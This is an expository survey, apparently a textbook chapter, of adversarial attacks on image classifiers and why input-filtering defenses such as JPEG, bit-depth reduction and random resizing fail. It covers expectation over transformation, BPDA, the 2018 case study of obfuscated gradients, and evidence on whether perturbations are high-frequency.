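Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector mistook one perturbed sign for a sports ball in two frames and labelled it correctly in the rest. It detected the other perturbed signs about as well as the clean ones. They argued that a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would still stop.

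The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the clean printed signs, so the comparison at that distance rests on few images. Greater distance also didn't always weaken the attack. For FGSM attacks on a traffic-sign classifier, the destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres, probably because those perturbations had a coarser pattern that showed up better from further away. The only test of angle was a small lab experiment.

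The main limitation is that Lu and colleagues computed each perturbation for a single digital image, without accounting for the camera's movement. They recognized this and asked whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### The 3D-printed turtle

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) showed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that robust adversarial examples exist. They 3D-printed a toy turtle and a baseball with colour patterns designed to fool the Inception-v3 classifier from any side. They picked the target classes at random, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball, and took 100 photographs of each object from many viewpoints.

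| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unperturbed copies of both objects correctly every time. When it didn't give the perturbed copies the target label, it often gave one related to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

They also ran larger tests in simulation. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed perturbations meant to survive random shifts, rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, brightness changes and added noise. Under new random transformations, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 pairs of a 3D model and a target class, the average was 83.4% over random poses.

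The turtle is strong evidence against the argument about angle, because the simulated poses included every possible rotation. It is weaker evidence against the argument about distance. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues attacked a classifier instead of a detector, and they varied the simulated camera distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, while Lu and colleagues had tripled theirs. But a change of viewpoint clearly offers no general protection once the attacker plans for it.

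### Expectation over transformation

The turtle was made with expectation over transformation (EOT). The method applies equally well to a random filter, where the transformation depends on the defender's random choice rather than the camera's position.

Let T be the distribution of transformations t that an image x′ may go through before it reaches the classifier. The attacker looks for the x′ within the budget that maximizes the expected loss

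F(x′) = E[L(f(t(x′)), y)], with t drawn from T

Xie and colleagues' filter has N = 12,528 patterns t₁, …, t_N. If pattern i has probability pᵢ, the expected loss is a weighted sum:

F(x′) = Σᵢ pᵢ · L(f(tᵢ(x′)), y)

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the probabilities don't depend on the image. Therefore

∇F(x′) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ∇L(f(tᵢ(x′)), y) = E[∇L(f(t(x′)), y)]

The gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient of the loss, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing k transformations at random and averaging the gradients of the loss under each one.

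For an attack with an L∞ budget, the algorithm is:

1. Start from the clean image or a random point within the budget.
2. Draw k transformations from T.
3. Apply each one to the current image, run the classifier, and backpropagate the loss through both the classifier and the transformation to the original pixels.
4. Average the k gradients and take a small step in the direction of the average's sign.
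5. Clip the image so that it stays within the budget and the valid range of intensities.
6. Return to step 2 and draw new transformations.

In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the target class instead of raising it for the true one. For the turtle, the transformation was the 3D rendering. In a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a linear combination of pixels in the turtle's colour pattern, plus a constant, so its derivatives are easy to compute. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues averaged over 40 poses at each step, replacing as few as 8 of them each time to save computation. They modelled lighting, camera noise and the printer's colour errors as further random transformations.

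#### Why the attacker doesn't need all 12,528 patterns

The error of an average over k random draws depends on k and on how much the gradients vary between patterns, not on the number of patterns. An exact gradient for Xie and colleagues' filter would take 12,528 passes through the network at every step. With 30 draws per step, an attacker can take 1,000 steps in 30,000 passes, fewer than two and a half exact steps would need. Each estimate is noisy, but the errors at different steps are independent and largely cancel.

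Training a neural network relies on the same principle. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, but a gradient computed on a small random batch is enough for each weight update.

Xie and colleagues had tried to approximate the full set of patterns with 21 fixed ones. Their Carlini-Wagner attack reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.6% on those 21 patterns, but to only 62.9% on randomly drawn ones, because the perturbation had overfitted to the 21. An attacker can adjust 268,203 intensities in an image of 299 × 299 pixels, so it is easy to find a change that fools the network on 21 patterns by exploiting details peculiar to them. An attack that minimizes the perturbation also does not strengthen it beyond what is needed to fool the network on all 21. If the attacker draws new patterns at every step, changes that exploit the details of one pattern do not help with the next, so only changes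 that work for most patterns accumulate.

#### What EOT can't do

EOT finds a perturbation only if one exists within the budget. A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues describe an extreme transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which would destroy any perturbation but also make the image unrecognizable to any classifier. A random filter therefore protects against EOT only if its range is wide enough to rule out every perturbation within the budget but narrow enough for the classifier to recognize clean images.

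### A differentiable version of JPEG

Step 3 of EOT requires a derivative for each transformation. Cropping, resizing and padding have one, because every output pixel is either a constant or a weighted average of input pixels. JPEG is harder to handle because its rounding step has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, built a version of JPEG that passes gradients. Most of the procedure needed no approximation. The colour conversion, the cosine transform and the division by the quantization table have simple derivatives, and averaging each 2 × 2 square of pixels takes care of the reduced colour resolution. For the rounding, they used

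r(x) = ⌊x⌉ + (x − ⌊x⌉)³

where ⌊x⌉ is x rounded to the nearest whole number. This function never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its slope is 3(x − ⌊x⌉)², which is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them.

In the earlier JPEG example, a checkerboard of 3 levels produced a value of 0.39 before rounding. True rounding turns this into 0 with a slope of 0, so the attacker can't tell from the slope that strengthening the checkerboard would help. Shin and Song's function gives 0.06 with a slope of 0.46. The positive slope leads the attacker to strengthen the checkerboard, and at 4 levels the pattern survives rounding.

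#### Results against the real encoder

Shin and Song attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images and tested the resulting images with an ordinary JPEG encoder. They computed gradients through the classifier alone, through JPEG at a single quality, or through four versions at once (no compression and qualities of 75, 50 and 25). The combined attack gave more weight to the versions it had fooled least so far. The table shows accuracy under ten steps of iterative FGSM with a budget of 3 levels out of 255.

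| Gradients computed through | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Classifier alone | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four versions | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

Strong compression seemed to work well against the static attack, preserving 44.2% accuracy at quality 25. An attacker who knew that the defender used quality 50 cut accuracy at that setting from 30.4% to 0.6%, but the same perturbation did no better than the static one at quality 25. The combined attack worked at all four settings. Shin and Song tested it only at the qualities they had attacked, so their table doesn't show how well it would work at others, such as 60. If the defender picks the quality at random, an attacker could draw qualities at random too, as in EOT.

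They also ran targeted attacks with a budget of 7 levels. At quality 25, the success rate rose from 0.1% for the static attack to 69.1% for the combined one. Shin and Song describe this as a 691-fold improvement, but the ratio is so large mainly because the static attack had succeeded on about one image in a thousand. With a budget of 9 levels, the combined attack succeeded 82.9% of the time according to their table. (Their text gives 89.2%, apparently by mistake.)

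### Backward pass differentiable approximation

JPEG has one non-differentiable step, which Shin and Song could replace by hand. Writing differentiable versions of quilting and total-variation minimization would take far more work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided that work by introducing backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which treats the filter as a black box.

The chain rule splits the defended system's gradient into two factors, the classifier's gradient at the filtered image and J_g, the matrix of the filter's derivatives. The attacker can compute the first but not the second. But a useful filter changes an image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can therefore pretend, for this factor only, that g is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Its derivative is the identity matrix, which leaves only the classifier's gradient:

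∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_zL(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

The attacker runs the real filter g, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and applies that gradient directly to the unfiltered pixels, as if g were the identity. If the identity is too crude an approximation, the attacker can use the derivatives of any differentiable function h with h(x) ≈ g(x). The attacker still uses g in the forward pass, which computes the output and the loss, and uses h only in the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

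The idea came from training networks that contain hard thresholds, which have the same problem as rounding. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, studied a trick that Geoffrey Hinton had proposed in a 2012 lecture and named it the straight-through estimator. The estimator treats the threshold as the identity during backpropagation. They noted that the resulting gradient is biased. It has the right sign when only one layer contains thresholds, but not necessarily when several layers do. Rounding an image's colours resembles the single-layer case, because the rounding happens once, before the network, and the rest of the gradient is exact.

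#### A worked example with one pixel

Suppose an image has one pixel, with a value of 0.410. The classifier labels it correctly as long as the value it receives is below 0.425, and the loss rises at a rate of 1 as that value increases. The filter rounds to 4 bits. The nearest levels are 0.400 and 0.467, and values above 0.433 round up to 0.467. The attacker can change the pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, in steps of 0.008.

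| Step | Pixel | After rounding | True gradient | BPDA gradient | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0 | +1 | Correct |
| 1 | 0.418 | 0.400 | 0 | +1 | Correct |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.400 | 0 | +1 | Correct |
| 3 | 0.434 | 0.467 | 0 | +1 | Wrong |

The true gradient is 0, because it is the classifier's gradient of 1 times the rounding function's derivative of 0. An attacker who follows it never changes the pixel. BPDA replaces the derivative of 0 with 1, so the attacker raises the pixel at every step. The first two steps don't affect the output. The third crosses the cutoff and changes the label, after the pixel has risen by a total of 0.024.

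Step 2 also shows why the real filter has to stay in the forward pass. At 0.426, the pixel exceeds 0.425 and already fools the classifier without the filter. An attacker who replaced the filter with the identity in both passes would be running an ordinary static attack on the classifier. They would stop at this step and report success, but the real filter would round the pixel back to 0.400.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using a stand-in for the filter on both passes, rather than only the backward pass, made the attack completely ineffective against PixelDefend, the trained purification model, and many times weaker against another defense. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) likewise recommends using the real filter on the forward pass, so that the attacker works with true loss values. The classifier's gradient also has to be computed at g(x) rather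 than at x, because it can change over short distances.

#### When the stand-in is good enough

Two functions can have similar values but very different derivatives. Rounding stays close to the identity everywhere, but its derivative is 0 at almost every point, while the identity's is 1. BPDA still works because the attacker needs the trend over one or more attack steps more than the slope at a single point, and over several quantization levels the output of rounding rises about as much as its input.

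The identity would be a bad stand-in for a filter that turns every image into its negative, because raising an input pixel lowers the output pixel, so the gradient would point the wrong way. It would also work badly for a filter that shifts the image by several pixels, because the attacker would apply each gradient to the wrong place. But such filters are easy to differentiate directly, so the attacker doesn't need the identity for them.

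Each BPDA step is only approximately right, so the attack often needs more steps than one with exact gradients. A better stand-in can help a great deal. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, compared several attacks on JPEG in front of a ResNet-50, with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255 on ImageNet:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.30% |
| Static attack on the classifier | 60.76% |
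| BPDA with the identity | 10.01% |
| Gradients through a differentiable JPEG | 5.19% |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate JPEG | 0.24% |

The trained network worked better than the differentiable JPEG, even though the differentiable JPEG copies each stage of the real procedure. A close copy of JPEG keeps some of its flat regions, while a trained network probably smooths them out. With 400 attack steps instead of ten, the differentiable JPEG also reduced accuracy to 0.02%.

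### The 2018 case study

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used these methods on nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose defenses that, by their account, had been presented as resistant to attackers with full knowledge of the defense, and left out those with a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that the defense has made useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

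They distinguish three causes. *Shattered* gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains a step such as rounding. *Stochastic* gradients vary because the defense is random, so a gradient computed for one random draw is unreliable for the next. *Vanishing or exploding* gradients arise when a defense runs a long chain of computations, and the product of their derivatives shrinks towards zero or becomes very large.

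#### Filter by filter

The filters proposed by Guo et al. and Xie et al. cause shattered gradients, stochastic gradients or both, and attackers use a different method to overcome each problem.

| Filter | Obstacle | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Random draw | EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | Random draw | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounding | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG | Rounding | BPDA with the identity |
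| Total-variation minimization | Random draw and no usable derivative | EOT and BPDA |
| Quilting | Random draw and no usable derivative | EOT and BPDA |

For total-variation minimization, the combined attack draws several random sets of pixels and rebuilds the image from each with the real solver. It computes the classifier's gradient at each rebuilt image and uses the average as the gradient for the original image. For quilting, it does the same with several quilted versions. Guo and colleagues had expected the cutting step in quilting to complicate any differentiable approximation. BPDA avoids approximating that step by treating quilting as the identity function when computing gradients, which works because a quilted image closely resembles the original.

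Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reproduced Guo and colleagues' results on an Inception-v3 network, then attacked the filters in front of it. For each image, they chose a random wrong class and tried to make the network assign it, which is harder than causing any error. They succeeded on every image, and accuracy under the strongest defense fell to 0%. They attacked the filters separately because a combination is usually not much stronger than its best part, as He and colleagues had found in 2017.

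The budget was the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered, with the perturbation's L2 norm limited to 0.01 times that of the image, against 0.06 in their main comparisons. The text of the case study equates 0.01 with a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per intensity, but its summary table gives 0.005, which must be right. If an image's intensities have a root-mean-square value of about 0.5, 1% of that is 0.005, or slightly more than one level out of 255.

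In their published paper, Guo and colleagues claim robustness only against gray-box and black-box attackers, though the case study describes the paper differently. The new attacks therefore don't contradict the paper's measurements, but they do contradict its design rule, because randomness and non-differentiability both proved easy to bypass.

EOT was equally effective against random resizing and padding. The strongest attack that Xie and colleagues had tried left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced this to 0.0%, again forcing a chosen label every time, with a smaller perturbation limit of 8 levels instead of 10. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the system misclassified the image in all ten random draws. A defender would therefore gain little by classifying the same image several times and taking a vote.

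#### Other defenses that change the input

*Thermometer encoding*, a relative of bit-depth reduction, replaces each intensity with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. BPDA, using a smooth ramp in place of each jump from 0 to 1, reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The combination was weaker than adversarial training alone, which had about 50% accuracy at the same budget, probably because the inventors had trained the network on examples from a weaker attack and it never learned to resist strong ones.

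PixelDefend's inventors had claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with an ordinary classifier. They thought attacking the whole system was impractical because gradients vanish in the long procedure that rebuilds the image. BPDA skips that procedure when computing gradients, and it reduced accuracy to 9%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also found that placing PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

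Defense-GAN was partly successful. It uses a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images, and replaces each input with the closest image that the generator can make. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial MNIST digits among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defense would leave those digits unchanged, and they would be misclassified. The actual defense finds the closest image only approximately, and this error happened to push the digits back to the correct class. A BPDA attack on the actual defense reduced accuracy to 55%. The existence of adversarial digits among the generator's outputs is relevant to the manifold explanation of adversarial examples, because even projecting inputs exactly onto a learned set of natural-looking images would not have removed them.

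The two defenses without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training and no filter. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not reduce either defense's claimed robustness. The better of the two, by Mądry and colleagues, had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

### Warning signs of obfuscated gradients

Researchers can often spot the problem in their own results before anyone breaks their defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five signs:

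- **One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.** An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- **Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.** An attacker with more information should never do worse. In the thermometer-encoding paper, perturbations computed on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left 80%.
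- **Attacks without a budget don't always succeed.** If the attacker may change the image completely, every classifier should fail. The Defense-GAN paper reported an attack with unlimited distortion that fooled its most vulnerable model only 30% of the time.
- **Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** If trying 100,000 random points within the budget turns up an adversarial example, a working gradient attack should have found one too.
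- **A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.** A larger budget includes all the perturbations of the smaller one and many more.

In the paper on random resizing and padding, accuracy was 32.8% under one-step FGSM and 62.9% under the iterative Carlini-Wagner attack. The comparison isn't exact, because FGSM used its whole perturbation budget while Carlini-Wagner searched for the smallest perturbation. Guo and colleagues' results for total-variation minimization look similar, but those attacks didn't account for the filter.

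These signs still turn up in recent work. Räber and colleagues tested Hyperprior, a neural network trained to compress images, as a filter in front of a ResNet-50. At a budget of 4/255, an attack using the filter's true gradients left 78.84% accuracy, practically the same as without an attack. Even 400 steps at a budget of 16/255 left 77.84%. A static attack that ignored the filter did far better, leaving only 48.76% at 4/255. The attack through Hyperprior worked about as well when random numbers replaced the filter's gradients, so the true gradients evidently carried almost no useful information. BPDA with a trained stand-in reduced accuracy to 0.98% at 4/255.

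Athalye, Carlini and Wagner caution that the list may not cover every case, so a defense that shows none of the signs may still be vulnerable to an untried attack. They recommend that every paper proposing a defense include an attack designed specifically against it.

### What a defender may keep secret

A defender could try to hide the network's architecture, weights, training method, training data, or the random numbers drawn at test time. Some defenders also limit whether an attacker can submit images and see the results. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner accept that some of this, such as the weights, may stay secret, but they say that in any convincing threat model the attacker should at least know the architecture and training method and be able to query the system.

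They reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation. If an attack takes ten seconds against one defense and one second against another, but succeeds equally often, the first defense is no more robust than the second. The same objection applies to the claim that attacking 12,528 patterns would take too long, and EOT avoids most of that work anyway.

Secrecy might matter most for quilting. After corresponding with Guo and colleagues, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner added that the defense may be stronger if the attacker doesn't fully know the quilting process, but they did not test this. The defender could keep the collection of patches secret and, as with a cryptographic key, replace it after a leak. But the patches came from ImageNet's public training photographs, so an attacker could cut new collections from the same photographs and use EOT to average over them. Athalye, Engstrom and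 colleagues had similarly used EOT to average over lighting and printing errors that they couldn't measure exactly.

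## Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency noise?

EOT and BPDA can help an attacker find perturbations that survive a filter only if such perturbations exist. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio inferred from their blurring results that adversarial noise lies mostly in high spatial frequencies. If that were true of all adversarial noise, a filter that removes fine detail would remove the perturbation and leave the objects in the image recognizable.

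Early papers on filtering tended to run three claims together:

- Standard attacks put much of a perturbation's energy into high frequencies.
- Adversarial perturbations are fragile, so a small change to the image undoes them.
- Every adversarial perturbation has to be high-frequency and fragile.

A filter can stop a static attack whose perturbations happen to be high-frequency or fragile, but it can stop an adaptive attack only if every perturbation within the budget has one of these properties.

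### Measuring a perturbation's spectrum

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a direction, an amplitude and a frequency, which can be counted in cycles across the image. A wave's energy is proportional to its amplitude squared. To measure a perturbation's spectrum, researchers subtract the clean image from the adversarial one, transform the difference, and average each wave's amplitude over many images. JPEG's cosine transform can also measure the spectrum when applied to a whole image.

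Whether a perturbation counts as high-frequency depends on whether it is compared with a photograph or with random noise. Photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies, while random noise has a flat spectrum, with the same expected energy at every frequency. The cosine transform of a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 coefficients per colour, and only 28 × 28 of them, or one in 64, are in the lowest eighth of frequencies in both directions. Random noise therefore has about 98% of its energy in the other coefficients. A strong blur removes most of this noise and keeps most of the photograph's energy, even though the noise's spectrum is flat.

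### Evidence from compression

In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) compared JPEG with JPEG2000, a later format that also suppresses high frequencies. JPEG2000 uses wavelets, which are short, localized waves, and doesn't need to divide the image into small blocks, so it avoids JPEG's visible block edges. The researchers attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images and compressed the adversarial images to the smallest files their software could produce. The table gives the accuracy, with ε on the 0–255 scale.

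| Compression | FGSM, ε = 5 | FGSM, ε = 10 | FGSM, ε = 20 | Basic iterative, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| JPEG | 47.5% | 40.0% | 37.8% | 22.9% |
| JPEG2000 | 63.4% | 52.3% | 42.8% | 51.1% |

Aydemir and colleagues concluded that suppressing high frequencies was the main reason for the improvement, but they didn't test this separately from the other effects of compression. The JPEG2000 files were about 5 KB and the JPEG files 9 to 11.5 KB, so the two formats didn't discard the same amount of information. When the team matched the formats by how much they changed the image, JPEG2000 did better in nine of 16 comparisons and JPEG in six, with one tie. All the attacks were static, meaning they weren't adapted to the defense.

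Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, object to this kind of evidence in general. The natural control would be to remove low frequencies instead and see whether the attack still works. But low frequencies carry much of the information about the correct label, so removing them lowers accuracy whether or not they contain the perturbation. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues call the view that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise a misconception that the early success of blurring and JPEG had reinforced.

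More recent evidence comes from perturbations that people add to pictures to stop image generators from learning to copy them. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) write in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* that these perturbations tend towards high frequencies, which is why JPEG weakens them. They trained a generator on protected pictures of an object and scored how closely its output resembled the real object. Training on unprotected pictures gave a score of 0.46. One kind of protection, ADM+, lowered the score to 0.10, and compressing the protected pictures with JPEG at quality 25 raised it to 0.36.

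However, they plot the spectra of the generator's latents, its internal compressed representations, rather than of the pixels. ADM+ raised the latents' high-frequency energy, while two other protections lowered it, and JPEG still helped against both. For one of these, EA, it raised the score from 0.10 to 0.33, nearly as much as for ADM+. So JPEG's benefit did not depend on excess high-frequency energy, at least in the latents. Styborski and colleagues also found that the pixel changes clustered near the positive and negative limits of the budget before compression and formed a bell curve around zero afterward. They suggest that JPEG had replaced a carefully optimized pattern with random errors, which fits the claim that perturbations are fragile better than the claim that they are high-frequency.

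### The spectra of standard attacks

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran PGD on every test image and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. For an ordinarily trained network, the energy was spread evenly over all frequencies. These perturbations therefore have a larger share of their energy at high frequencies than photographs do, but no larger a share than random noise. *Feature Distillation* had also found a nearly random spread.

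For an adversarially trained network, the same attack produced mostly low-frequency perturbations, with a spectrum like that of natural images. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) also reports a shift toward lower frequencies on ImageNet. The spectrum therefore depends on the network under attack, and a filter tuned to remove perturbations for an ordinary network may not remove those for a more robust one.

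The answer also depends on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies of a perturbation most affect a ResNet-18's output. On CIFAR-10 these were mostly high, but shifted lower after adversarial training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of it, they were low to middle even with ordinary training. The pattern was the same for a second architecture, for an L2 attack, and for shrunken ImageNet pictures, so image size alone doesn't explain it. When the team confined attacks to one frequency at a time, high frequencies worked better against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and low ones against the adversarially trained version.

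Maiya and colleagues attribute the differences to the dataset alone, but later studies find that the model also matters. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that the spectrum depends on both the data and the frequencies the model relies on. It finds CIFAR-10 networks vulnerable at low and high frequencies and Tiny ImageNet networks mainly at low ones. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) find that a network's frequency sensitivity varies with the dataset, training method and architecture.

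Maiya and colleagues note that taking the sign of the gradient, as FGSM and PGD do, turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content. For example, if the gradient is a smooth wave, its sign is a square wave. Only 8/π², or about 81%, of a square wave's energy is at the original frequency, and the rest is at higher frequencies. This may be one reason Yin and colleagues found a flat spectrum on CIFAR-10 while Maiya and colleagues, who measured gradients, found more weight at high frequencies.

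#### A finer division into bands

In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used wavelets to split each image into a low and a high frequency band, then split every band twice more to get eight. In each band they computed the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial images, which is 1 if the two are identical or differ only in overall strength. Averaged over three datasets, several networks, and the FGSM and PGD attacks, the similarity was 0.9996 in the lowest band and 0.7702 in the highest. The smallest value, 0.6473, was in a band between them.

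Zhang and colleagues conclude that the important perturbations lie in "high-frequency components of low-frequency bands", but their paper's conclusion section places them in the lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands. Either way, their similarity measure can't show where a perturbation has most of its energy, because it also depends on how strong the image is in each band. For example, a perturbation could be equally strong in two bands and unrelated to the image's content. If the image were about 40 times as strong in one band as in the other, the similarities could be 0.9996 and 0.65, close to the values they found.

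Their attack experiments are better evidence of what an attacker can do. The attack changed random points in chosen bands and kept each change that lowered the network's confidence in the correct label. Against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the best single band to attack was the lowest, where the adversarial and clean images looked most alike. Attacks confined to that band succeeded on 95.5% of images. Attacks confined to either of two higher bands, including the one with the smallest similarity, succeeded on only 63.7% and 82.2%, and needed larger perturbations on average. Attacking all three bands together succeeded on 99.5%.

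### Fragility depends on the attack

The early filtering tests gave good evidence that some perturbations are fragile. Xie and colleagues, for example, undid nearly all DeepFool perturbations by shifting the image one pixel. A shift removes almost no energy at any frequency, but it misaligns the perturbation with the details that the attack exploited, especially if the pattern is fine. A one-pixel shift exactly reverses stripes that repeat every two pixels, but it moves a wave that repeats every 16 pixels by only a sixteenth of a cycle. High-frequency perturbations may therefore be more fragile, but a filter doesn't have to remove high frequencies to disrupt them.

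An attacker can also make perturbations less fragile. To create perturbations that also fool other networks, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, added random noise to several copies of an image at each step and followed the average of their gradients, much as in EOT. Among ImageNet images perturbed to fool a DenseNet-121, the share that also fooled a ResNet-34 rose from 59.9% to 87.2% at a budget of 15 levels. The new perturbations also had lower destruction rates under blurring, JPEG compression and rotation, although the attack used only random noise. Fragility therefore depends on how the attacker searches, and an attacker can reduce it without knowing the exact filter.

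### Attacks confined to low frequencies

The claim that every adversarial perturbation must be high-frequency is easy to test, because an attacker can simply forbid high frequencies. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, built each perturbation from a small block of cosine coefficients. At every step, their attack:

1. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels;
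2. applies the cosine transform to the gradient and discards every coefficient above a chosen frequency;
3. uses the rest to update the perturbation's low-frequency coefficients;
4. turns these coefficients back into pixels with the inverse transform.

They combined this with the Carlini-Wagner attack against an ImageNet network. The last column of the table shows their mean squared errors converted to root-mean-square changes on the 0–255 scale.

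| Frequencies allowed in each direction | Adjustable values | Success rate | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 levels |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 levels |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 levels |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 levels |

The attack still fooled the network on every image when restricted to one in 64 of the original dimensions. The perturbations had to be about 60% larger but were still too small to see. Adversarial perturbations therefore don't have to be high-frequency, at least for an undefended network.

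#### Low frequencies against JPEG and rounding

Guo, Frank and Weinberger also tested defended systems with the boundary attack, which uses only the system's output label. The attack starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the image misclassified. They compared ordinary random steps with low-frequency ones on 1,000 images, using a ResNet-50 defended by either JPEG compression at quality 75 or 3-bit rounding.

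The attack made no progress against either filter with ordinary steps, a failure that could easily have been mistaken for robustness. With low-frequency steps, it reduced the mean squared error to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, a typical change of about 8 levels out of 255. The same code worked against both filters with no information about them except the defended system's answers. *Guessing Smart* (2018) applied the same idea with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used for textures in computer graphics.

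#### Fewer dimensions or lower frequencies?

Limiting an attack to low frequencies also leaves it fewer dimensions to search, which could be the real reason it succeeds. To separate the two explanations, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, confined attacks to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of coefficients each time (in one setting, 128 × 128 out of 299 × 299, or 18.3%). Low frequencies always worked best.

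Their targets included the filters of the top four defenses in the NIPS 2017 contest: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, geometric distortions, and a median filter. They placed each filter in front of the same adversarially trained network, but computed the perturbations for the network alone, with a budget of 16 levels for untargeted attacks. Unrestricted perturbations often failed against the filters. Low-frequency ones succeeded far more often, and the winning denoiser gave no protection against them. Because the attacks were static, the attacker only had to avoid the frequencies that filters usually remove.

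Sharma and colleagues also found that the restricted attack did worse than the unrestricted one against an undefended network, as one would expect, and against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The second network's error rate under attack fell from 54.6% with all 32 × 32 frequencies to 46.4% with the lowest 16 × 16 and 26.5% with the lowest 4 × 4. Its error rate without any attack was 12.9%, so even an attack using only 16 frequencies per colour roughly doubled it.

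The low-frequency perturbations were also visible at 16 levels, as faint smooth patterns. People still recognized the objects, but a defender could fairly argue that the filters had forced the attacker to make visible changes. Their visibility depends on the budget. Maiya and colleagues used 4 levels on ImageNet and report that low-frequency perturbations were imperceptible on the larger datasets.

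### Why a stronger filter doesn't solve the problem

A Gaussian blur multiplies the amplitude of each wave in an image by a fixed factor that shrinks as the frequency rises. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces stripes that repeat every two pixels by about 99%, but a wave that repeats every 16 pixels by only 7%. When an attacker backpropagates through the blur, the chain rule multiplies each frequency in the classifier's gradient by the same factors, so the gradient for the whole system is already weighted towards waves that the blur keeps. Median filtering and total-variation minimization also let broad, smooth changes through.

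Yin and colleagues tested how sensitive networks are to single waves by adding them one at a time to test images, with a random sign and no use of gradients. Ordinarily trained networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. These waves were stronger than usual perturbations, with an L2 norm of 15.7 on ImageNet, while a budget of 8/255 allows at most about 12. Still, if unoptimized waves can cause errors at so many frequencies, an attacker who optimizes within the frequencies a defense leaves in place should find errors easily. Yin and colleagues conclude that JPEG, or any other method that removes high frequencies, should not be expected to withstand worst-case perturbations.

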